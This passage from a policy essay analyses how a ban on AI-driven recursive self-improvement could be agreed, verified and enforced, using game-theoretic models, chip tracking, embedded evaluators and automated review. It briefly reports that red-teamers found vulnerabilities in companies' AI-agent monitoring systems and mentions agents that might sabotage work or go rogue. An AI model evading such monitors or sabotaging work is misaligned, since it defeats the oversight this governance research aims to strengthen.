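| Halts for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

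The ceiling and the older-models rule slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries are running very dangerous systems, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. A fixed limit on computing power spreads the delay over the whole period and avoids much of this problem.

The middle column assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, neither rule raises the overall risk, but the leader can do little to lower it. Gan's percentages describe one scenario and are not forecasts. The comparison is still useful because, with or without that assumption, the follower's behaviour limits what a national law can achieve.

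Gan does not model a ban on AI-driven successor development. A freeze on research models would work like the older-models rule, except that the gap would widen every month, so one country acting alone would probably face the same problem.

A 12-month joint pause is barely better than the leader pausing alone, with a 27% chance of catastrophe rather than 29%. But a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%, or to 79% if both countries must run to the end. These figures assume that neither country cheats. Gan examines cheating separately in a game about monitoring.

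### Chinese, open-weight and start-up developers

In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months. If Amodei is right that Chinese models trail by 6 to 12 months, they are at least as far behind as that follower. American rivals are closer to the leader and have much more computing power than Chinese developers. Any ban therefore has to cover the leading American companies from its first day, but there may be somewhat more time to bring in Chinese ones.

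The leader can gain some of that time by guarding its methods. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time only to 13.3 months.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and some are only a few months behind the leaders. Once the weights are public, no law can undo their release. If a ban limited the companies it covered to today's best models, an open-weight developer outside it would eventually publish a better one, and the covered companies would be tempted to use it for their research. The law should therefore restrict which models a company uses for AI research, whoever built them.

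Some start-ups exist specifically to build AI that improves itself. A ban would end their business, so they are very unlikely to join a pact, and a government would have to compel them. A legislature might want to exempt them because they are small. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a start-up with 1% of the leader's research computing power would work at a tenth of its speed. If the start-up were six months behind and copied nothing, it would catch up in about 24 months by Gan's formula.

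The exemption probably wouldn't stay safe, because it would make the start-up one of the few companies legally free to run RSI. Investors would pour money into it, and researchers from the covered companies might move there. With a quarter of the leader's research computing power, it would need only eight months. An exemption should therefore end automatically when a company's computing power passes a low limit.

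### What governments had agreed by December 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, now has 1,386 signatures. In a comment published with it, Meta's Shengjia Zhao wrote, "This works only if it is done internationally."

On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement at the United Nations (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, a day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries. They included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability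 thresholds.

An institution like that could run a ban, but the leaders did not ask for one. Among campaigners, Aguirre asked every country to halt RSI development, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other groups, urged countries to limit it. In the same week, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

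On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits developers to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. A company needs these mechanisms to obey an order to stop, but the declaration does not say when companies must use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both this declaration and the White House accord.

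The US and China, the two governments that matter most, have talked to each other, but about narrower subjects. At a summit in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

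An agreement about military decisions limits how governments use AI, not how companies build it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two leaders still differ on the broader question, at least in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would have the United States and China lead a coalition, is therefore far from either government's position.

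| Instrument | Developers it could bind | What a cheat would face | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact between companies | Any that sign, in any country | Whatever the contract provides, if a court will enforce it | Competition law |
| Voluntary accord | None in law | Bad publicity | No legal force, and no limit on AI-driven successor development |
| National statute | All those in the country, and to some extent those that sell there | Fines or other legal penalties | Trump's opposition to new rules, and rivals abroad |
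| International agreement | All those in the countries that join | Whatever member governments agree and carry out | Trump's rejection of global rules |

### A ban that waits for enough parties

The conditional signature that would test developers' sincerity also protects whoever signs first. A ban can include the same condition, so that it becomes binding only once enough parties have signed, and its drafter has to decide how many are enough.

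Suppose five developers play the extended version of Conitzer's game, with r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. If all five run RSI, each gets a benefit of 1 and suffers damage of 0.8 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.4, for a net payoff of −1.4. The table shows what happens as more developers accept a ban they can't break.

| Developers that have joined | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1.4 |
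| 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

If the ban bound each developer as soon as it signed, the first to sign would fall from −1.4 to −2.0, so nobody would go first. If it took effect only when all five had signed, signing early would leave a developer no worse off. Nobody could gain by waiting either, because without the fifth signature everyone would stay at −1.4 instead of reaching 0.

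Three members are enough for each to do better than in the full race, so a drafter might set the threshold at three. But every developer would then rather be one of the two outsiders, and they could spend years waiting for one another to sign. With three members, an outsider gets −0.2 and would fall to −0.8 by joining. A penalty on outsiders of more than 0.6, such as the exclusion from members' markets that Aguirre proposes, would make joining the better choice for both.

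Requiring all five has the opposite problem, because any one of them can block the ban. A developer that thinks RSI is fairly safe would refuse, or demand large concessions to sign. A threshold based on size is a reasonable compromise. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for two thirds of consumption. An AI ban could base its threshold on shares of computing power, and could also require particular parties, such as the United States and China.

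Governments could make their bans conditional on each other without creating the global regulator that Trump rejects. Congress could pass a ban that takes effect once China has an equivalent law in force, and China could pass one that takes effect once the United States does. Each law would have to treat the other as in force if this were the only condition left to meet, because otherwise neither would take effect.

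Meanwhile, American companies would keep racing each other. Congress could instead start the ban at home and let it expire after a year unless China had joined. On Gan's assumptions, the leader could halt completely for about a year before its rival caught up, and it would lose less of its lead under a ban that still allowed AI assistance.

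## Check whether developers are complying

A ban that takes effect only after enough parties sign protects a developer from stopping alone, but not from a rival that signs and then cheats. Each party therefore needs a way to verify that the others are complying. This means finding out whether each developer is training large models, what it uses its computers for, and whether people or AI systems direct its research.

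### Why it is hardest to tell who directs the research

Large-scale training is hard to hide, and an inspector with access to a data centre or its records can learn what the chips are used for. But even a complete record of chip use might not show whether people or an AI directed the research.

Suppose a researcher proposes an experiment and asks an AI agent to write the code and run it. In another case, an agent proposes the same experiment and runs it after a researcher clicks "approve". The code, chip use and results are identical in both cases, and only the messages between researcher and agent might show which of them proposed the experiment.

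AI-run research doesn't use computing power in a distinctive way either. An agent thinking through research ideas is doing inference, which means running a trained model, and companies also use inference to serve customers. An inspector who could only tell training from inference might mistake AI research for customer use.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on research, from search warrants to automated code review. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense but would still give rivals more confidence that developers are complying. Scher leaves open which research to ban and considers what would make a ban easier or harder to check.

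How well compliance can be checked depends largely on how many chips the forbidden work needs. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Scher co-wrote, would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so its chip limit alone would not catch such work. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, which are easier to detect. Nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier research depends on large experiments.

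Scher thinks the people able to advance frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. Criminal penalties would deter many of them, and Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Automating AI research makes compliance harder to check in some ways and easier in others. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, and once they are good enough, a secret project needs only computers. But there are fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI system all day than to monitoring a person.

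Compliance with a ban on AI-driven successor development is easier to check because the developers it covers are known companies with enormous data centres, where cheating would benefit them most. Inspectors mostly have to catch these companies misusing machines they have declared. Secret government projects are a separate and harder problem.

### Counting chips and auditing data centres

The least intrusive method is to find the chips. In MIRI's draft, governments would use sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption and intelligence gathering to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, and would first determine whether each group was training a model or running one.

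Chip counting could reveal a large undeclared data centre during construction, and audits could reveal an oversized training run in progress. Neither would show whether people or an AI chose the experiments. The owner would have to disclose how much computing power it has and where. Companies treat that information as commercially sensitive, and a government may not want a rival to know where its data centres are.

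Scher particularly values having inspectors review the training code that runs on large monitored clusters. A secret project with few chips would want to use a big cluster to profit from its discoveries, and the code would contain a method that inspectors didn't recognise. Under MIRI's treaty, a relevant new method would itself be suspicious. If a ban still allowed human-led research, inspectors would have to trace each new method to the people who developed it, which takes more work and exposes more of the company's secrets.

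### Chips that report or limit their own use

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could certify what the chip has done and enforce limits on what it does next.

To enforce a freeze on the models that companies may use for AI research, chips in a research cluster could be restricted to running models on an approved list. This would prevent violations instead of revealing them afterwards. Scher warns that it is hard to show that a model on such a list can't do forbidden research. A freeze avoids some of that difficulty because the list would consist of models already in use when the law took effect, so nobody would have to prove what those models couldn't do. Scher also notes that the closest precedent, the digital locks that media companies use against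 copying, has a poor record.

Chinese and American companies would have little reason to trust a security processor designed in the other's country. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each chip could have two security processors, one from each side, and shut down if their outputs disagreed. They think that even doubling the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

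Someone could still tamper with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a manufacturer altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 95% for 3,000. Sampling therefore protects well against tampering on the scale that a secret research programme needs, but poorly against a handful of altered chips, which might be enough to steal a model.

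The main drawback is the time it would take to deploy this hardware. Existing chips don't have it, so governments would have to register those chips and monitor them in other ways until companies replaced them. A ban that began in 2027 would almost certainly have to start without the hardware.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can ask about things that chips don't record, such as who set the research agenda for the next model and how often researchers reject the AI's proposals. If staff approved thousands of experiments a week and rejected almost none, an evaluator would have good reason to conclude that the AI was in charge.

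Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Scher gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

An evaluator already working inside a company might need only weeks to notice a change in who directs the research. But evaluators see only the systems the company opens to them, so they would miss work on other machines unless they also had a full account of its computing power. They also learn more of the company's secrets than any other inspector, because they have to read the research to tell who is directing it.

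### Automated review of code and conversations

Scher expects automated methods to work best for monitoring known companies. One AI system would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Another would screen inference, including the prompts that staff and agents write and the answers they get. Screening inference matters more for this ban, because those conversations are the most likely place to find out who proposed an experiment.

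Scher points out that many AI companies already screen their customers' conversations for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the screening covered every machine would be much harder.

The reviewing system would also have to be hard to fool, and evidence from similar systems is not encouraging. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI with similar results. Both companies want these systems to catch misbehaving agents, but a system that checks whether developers are complying would have to work even when the developer hosting it wanted it to fail.

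Two cheaper measures would support it. Developers could file their research plans in advance. If inspectors then found work outside the plan, either they had misjudged it or the company had clearly broken the rules. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. Scher thinks these statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, but they would make it harder for a manager to break the ban without involving people who had something to lose.

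Inspectors could also look for results that the permitted work can't explain. If a developer's models improved much faster than they should under the ban, the developer would have to explain why. But inspectors would need access to unreleased models to see this reliably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's internal models remove the doubt its public models leave about whether progress has sped up.

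The measurement is also imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's benchmark estimate of how many times faster Anthropic's models are improving. A test this imprecise might catch a developer improving its models at five times the permitted pace, but not one that moderately exceeded the limit.

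### Interviews and whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of detecting secret projects, and governments already know how to use both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes a reward of 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers too, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

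A project run by AI has fewer people who could report a violation. Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each month. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a month is 87%. If ten know, the chance is 10% within a month and 70% within a year. So whistleblowing gets weaker as a developer comes closer to full autonomy, which is what a ban most needs to prevent.

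The table compares methods for checking compliance with a ban on AI-driven successor development. The timings are rough judgements, since nobody has yet used any of these methods to enforce such a ban.

| Method | What it could catch | How soon | What it would miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and auditing data centres | Large undeclared data centres and training runs | Months before a new site opens, or during a run | Small clusters, and who directs the research | How much computing power a developer has, and where |
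| Chips that report or limit their own use | Use of a model that is not on the approved list | Immediately | Older chips, and what people do with an approved model | Little, if the design has no back door |
| Embedded evaluators | AI directing research at a known company | Weeks | Machines and records that the company keeps from them | Nearly everything, to a few people |
| Automated review | AI agents starting forbidden work on monitored systems | Hours or days | Work on unmonitored systems, or work that fools the reviewer | Nearly everything to the reviewing system, and little to people |
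| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Anything from days to never | Projects that few people know about | Whatever the informant knows |

### What embedded evaluation has delivered so far

METR has done more of this work than anyone else, and its access has grown quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers all four companies and notes almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

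In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much.

The work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 went furthest, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of what Anthropic showed it, which included data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. 春夏冬's Japanese-language report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), adds that the team had six members, with company computers, desks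 and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR's access let it read a private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2, which is also the company's own safety threshold. A developer under a ban would often have an incentive to describe a borderline case the same way, and an evaluator with the original figures could correct the description.

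Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions, but it could redact any non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the key evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

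The difference from the spring probably comes from the subject. The spring study was about whether a company's AI agents might go rogue, and companies can reveal a lot about that without helping their rivals. The autumn study was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and evidence on that comes close to describing how the company does its research. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI-driven successor development would need the second kind.

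METR reports that even with full access, its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations. METR was also working with a company that had invited it in, so its record doesn't show whether evaluators would find a project that a company was trying to hide.

Company control over evaluations is a bigger obstacle than the number of evaluators. Covering the five leading American developers at the same intensity would take about a dozen people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it need not depend on the companies for money. But Anthropic still decides which evaluators it invites and what they may publish, and a ban would have to take both decisions away from the companies it covers.

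### When openness threatens security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the conflict behind these redactions explains why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. They say monitoring has to make a country's weapons programme open enough to assure its rivals that it is complying, but not so open that they could use what they learn against it. If no level of openness does both, the rivals keep arming, even though all of them would prefer a deal.

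AI developers face the same conflict. A company risks a competitor using its methods to catch up. For a government, an inspector's notes could also help a rival's spies, or help the rival's armed forces choose targets. Counting chips reveals fairly little, but finding out who directs the research, which is the hardest thing to check, reveals the most.

Evaluators can leak secrets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator working inside five competing companies would hold the secrets of all five, making it a more attractive target than any one of them.

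One answer is to publish the conclusions and keep the evidence private, as METR had to do for much of its autumn report. Anthropic argues that outside evaluators make this possible, because they can read what the company can't publish and share their reasoned conclusions. But competitors then have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that if evaluators publish only their conclusions, nobody can tell a good investigation from a friendly one. She wants them to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that competing companies can learn from one another's safety practices. That works well for evidence about safety, but publishing evidence about how to speed up research would teach rivals what a ban is meant to hold back.

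Cotra's second objection is that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. A ban could fix this by requiring a precise claim, such as that no model outside an approved list did research on the company's computers that month. An evaluator could then confirm or deny the claim while revealing very little else.

The evidence could also go to a government instead of to competitors. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and would like Congress to see METR's full report. American companies might accept the US government as a judge of one another's compliance, but China would not.

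Inspections between countries may have to rely more on machines. Scher's automated reviewers and Aarne and Petrie's chips would both report violations without revealing the research. Each side would still have to trust the reviewer, so Aarne and Petrie want both sides to build part of it. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, so the system would also need limits.

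Another approach is to make losing secrets less dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that believed this would have less to fear from opening its laboratories. But Patell and Guest find that such promises are hard to make credible when one side is certain to gain overwhelming power, because the gains from breaking them could exceed any penalty, and because leaders and their aims change.

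The most practical answer may be a rule that requires developers to disclose less, such as the freeze on research models. An inspector can use a fingerprint of a model's weights to check which model ran on which machines without seeing the weights or the experiments, whereas enforcing a ban on letting AI direct research requires someone to read the research. The freeze doesn't solve the problem Scher considers hardest, which is finding data centres that inspectors don't know exist. For that, governments would still depend on chip tracking, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

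## Make cheating unprofitable for as long as the ban lasts

Detecting violations deters cheating only if developers expect to lose by it. If a baker earns an extra $100 by opening on a Sunday and the town inspects one Sunday in five, the fine has to be more than $500 to deter him. AI developers are harder to deter because a cheater might gain enough power that nobody could collect the fine, and the temptation to cheat can grow the longer the ban lasts.

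### How large the penalty has to be

In Conitzer's game, a developer that secretly runs RSI while its rival holds back gains 1 − r. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability p and it then incurs a penalty F, also measured in units of the benefit from RSI. It expects to gain 1 − r − pF from cheating and 0 from complying, so cheating is unprofitable when pF is at least 1 − r.

At r = 3/4, the chance of catching a violation times the penalty, pF, has to be at least 1/4. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty has to be at least 1.25 times the whole benefit of RSI, so it would have to take some of what the cheater owned before as well as everything it gained. Confiscating the gains is enough on its own only if inspectors catch at least one violation in four.

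Deterring developers that worry less takes larger penalties. At r = 1/4, with the same inspectors, the penalty would have to be 3.75. A law can't set a different penalty for each developer based on its private opinion of the danger, so legislators have to make the penalty large enough to deter the least worried developer they want to bind.

Catching a violation early also helps. If inspectors stop a run before it does any good or harm, the cheater bears the penalty and gains nothing from the run. The required pF then falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). At r = 3/4, the penalty needed falls from 1.25 to 1 if inspectors catch one violation in five, and from 0.5 to 0.25 if they catch half.

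This all assumes that the rival is complying. Once the rival has cheated, a second run adds only ar to the damage, so a developer gains 1 − ar by cheating too. With a = 1/2 and r = 3/4, that is 0.625, two and a half times the gain from cheating first. If pF is 0.4, a developer that cheats on a compliant rival expects −0.15, so neither wants to go first. But if one cheats anyway, the other expects −0.75 from complying and −0.525 from cheating too. A penalty of this size therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which it can sustain a ban that both developers are following but can't restore one that has broken down.

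The two requirements differ most when a is close to 0, because a second run then adds almost no danger and the gain from joining in is nearly 1. If damage simply adds up, a is 1 and the requirements are equal. A ban could raise its penalties automatically after the first violation. It could also let inspectors certify that the violator has stopped, so that the other side does not keep racing because it is unsure.

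### When the only penalty is a return to racing

No court can fine the United States or China, so if one of them cheats, the most obvious penalty is that the other stops complying too. Whether that is enough to deter cheating depends on how much each side cares about the future.

Suppose two sides play Conitzer's game repeatedly, with r = 3/4 and damage that adds up. Each side gets 0 in any round when both hold back. A side that cheats gets 1/4 in that round, and from then on both race and each gets −1/2 per round. Let δ be the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that the game continues. Cheating is worth 1/4 − δ/(2(1 − δ)), which is positive only if δ is below 1/3, so a player that gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the current one will hold back.

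That condition is easy to satisfy if the other side notices the cheating at once. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheater collects 1/4 in each of them, and restraint requires δ^k ≥ 1/3. This means δ must be at least 0.58 for a two-round delay and at least 0.83 for a six-round delay.

The threat fails if the first violation is decisive. The cheater wins before its rival can punish it, so it compares the value of winning with the 0 it would get by complying, and cheats. Real violations would be decisive only some of the time. With δ = 0.9, if a decisive violation is worth 1/4 per round to the cheater, the threat still works as long as the chance that a violation is decisive is below 63%. If it is worth 1 per round, the limit falls to 30%.

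Aarne and Petrie include this chance of winning in a model of two rival states that already have an agreement. Each values continued cooperation at 1, winning the race at U, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If one side defects and the other finds out, both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the first defector wins with probability w. The agreement is stable if U(1 − c)w is less than 1.

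In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a state would defect only if it thought it had more than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection would make such confidence unlikely, because it keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to 50%. But the threshold is sensitive to what winning is worth, and falls to 56% if winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe stays the same.

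If the race is dangerous enough, a state won't defect even when it is certain to win. The paper gives the threshold for the chance of catastrophe as c = 1/U, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the threshold is 33% instead of 67%, so cooperation is more robust than the printed formula suggests. However, the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat. This makes racing more attractive than the model implies.

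### Gan's agreement game

These models leave out the cost of monitoring and treat every month of a ban the same. In Gan's agreement game, monitoring has a cost and the danger of cheating can grow over time.

In one model, two countries, one six months behind the other, consider a 36-month pause in making AI more capable, and each decides whether to comply or advance in secret. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The payoffs are based on assumed values for survival, control of the future and the cost of development, and on a chance of catastrophe that is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

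The countries also choose how much monitoring to buy, measured by the average number of times a month it would detect a continuing violation. Each country pays 27 per unit. Monitoring helps only if it exposes a cheater within the response window, in which case the other country resumes development and the cheater's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0.

An agreement has to pass two tests:

- **Monitoring must deter cheating.** A cheater gains 0.7 over compliance if nobody answers in time and loses 2.2 of its winnings if somebody does. The chance of a timely finding therefore has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. This is the condition on pF again, with p = 0.32 and F = 2.2.
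- **Monitoring must be worth paying for.** The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race to each country, so neither will pay more than that.

The response window starts at 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch a leader that has halted. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation has a 32% chance of finding it within 12, and costs each country 0.86. As the window shrinks, keeping that 32% chance requires more monitoring.

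| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. At that point, monitoring lowers the payoff by 1.5, which cancels the whole gain from cooperating. By month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but both would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than cooperate with the monitoring that deterrence requires.

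The window shrinks because the pause stops research but not chip purchases. In Gan's example, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, which doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day, with the same gap to close. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because much of its early progress comes from copying the leader, which more chips don't speed up.

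An inspection system that needs ten months to find a violation is good enough on the first day of the ban but too slow a year later, even if the rival's models appear unchanged to a government watching them. Gan suggests tightening detection standards over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a good deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
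|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's safety research. In the game, that reduction raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more affordable. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, a secret programme could not catch up before the pause ended.

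In the last row, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, which is less than the critical window, so an agreement isn't possible. This is a problem for near equals, such as the leading American companies. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then. Companies in the same country also have an advantage over Gan's two governments, because their own government can punish a cheater and they need not rely on each other's threats to race.

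### What the game leaves out

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of succeeding. The game assumes that governments weigh the odds and decide not to try, but a reckless government, or one that values dominance more than Gan assumes, might not be deterred. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times the most either would be willing to pay.

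The result also depends on a credible threat to resume development. The threat is credible in the example, because a country that resumes gets 1.0 and one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. But Gan also uses the risks from the underlying model of AI progress, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause has a 2.3% chance. With those risks, the leader would rather let its rival win than join the race, so the threat isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

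When Gan lowers the assumed chance that an unpaced takeoff ends in catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the threat to race is credible from the first day. But avoiding a race is then worth so little that cooperation can be sustained only for the first few days. The threat works best when the danger is large enough that both sides want a pause but not so large that neither would dare to end it.

Some of the game's simplifications make the dates too late. The game has no false alarms and no chance of a catastrophe before anyone can punish the cheater. Monitoring in the game costs only money, whereas real inspections also expose secrets. Other simplifications may make the dates too early. Gan treats being overtaken as losing the race, but in the underlying model a follower that cheats from the first day and passes the waiting leader still finishes second, because the leader restarts with far more computing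 power. Governments could also renew or renegotiate an agreement, which the game doesn't allow.

Gan points out that there is no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, so nobody should read 18.9 months as a forecast. The general result is more reliable. Under a ban on AI-driven successor development, human-led research would continue and chips would keep accumulating, so an illegal run would become faster and more tempting each year. Penalties and inspections that are strong enough when the ban starts could therefore become too weak later.

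### Which threats would anyone carry out?

A threat is credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out after a violation. Many of the harshest penalties are not credible because they hurt the punisher too.

Within one country, fines are the most credible penalty. They cost the government little to collect, and it can add prison terms for executives, who may fear those more than any loss to shareholders. But a court case can take years, and a developer may benefit from cheating within months. A government may also go easy on its leading company when a foreign rival is close behind, which is probably when the company is most tempted to cheat.

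A government could act faster by switching off the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only with a licence signed by the government of the country where they operate. Refusing to renew the licence would both punish the violation and end it, without anyone having to enter a data centre. It would also stop a company from secretly using chips it claimed to have lost, because those chips would need a licence too. Chips like these are not yet in use, and a government could abuse the power to turn them off.

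Countries face a harder choice between monitoring one another's chips but leaving them unrestricted, and building in shared rules that no country could change alone. Unrestricted chips would let a wronged country respond the day it discovers cheating, but the agreement could also collapse overnight into a race in which countries already have large stocks of chips. Built-in rules would prevent a sudden exit, but if one country found a way around them, its rival's chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that monitoring alone would probably be more stable.

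Sanctions are a credible threat between countries because they are fairly cheap to impose, but they are probably too weak to deter cheating on their own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that countries can't switch off each other's chips. A violation might then lead to sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still need to trade with those without it, which Finke considers uncertain. A government that expected to dominate the world economy would have little reason to protect its reputation.

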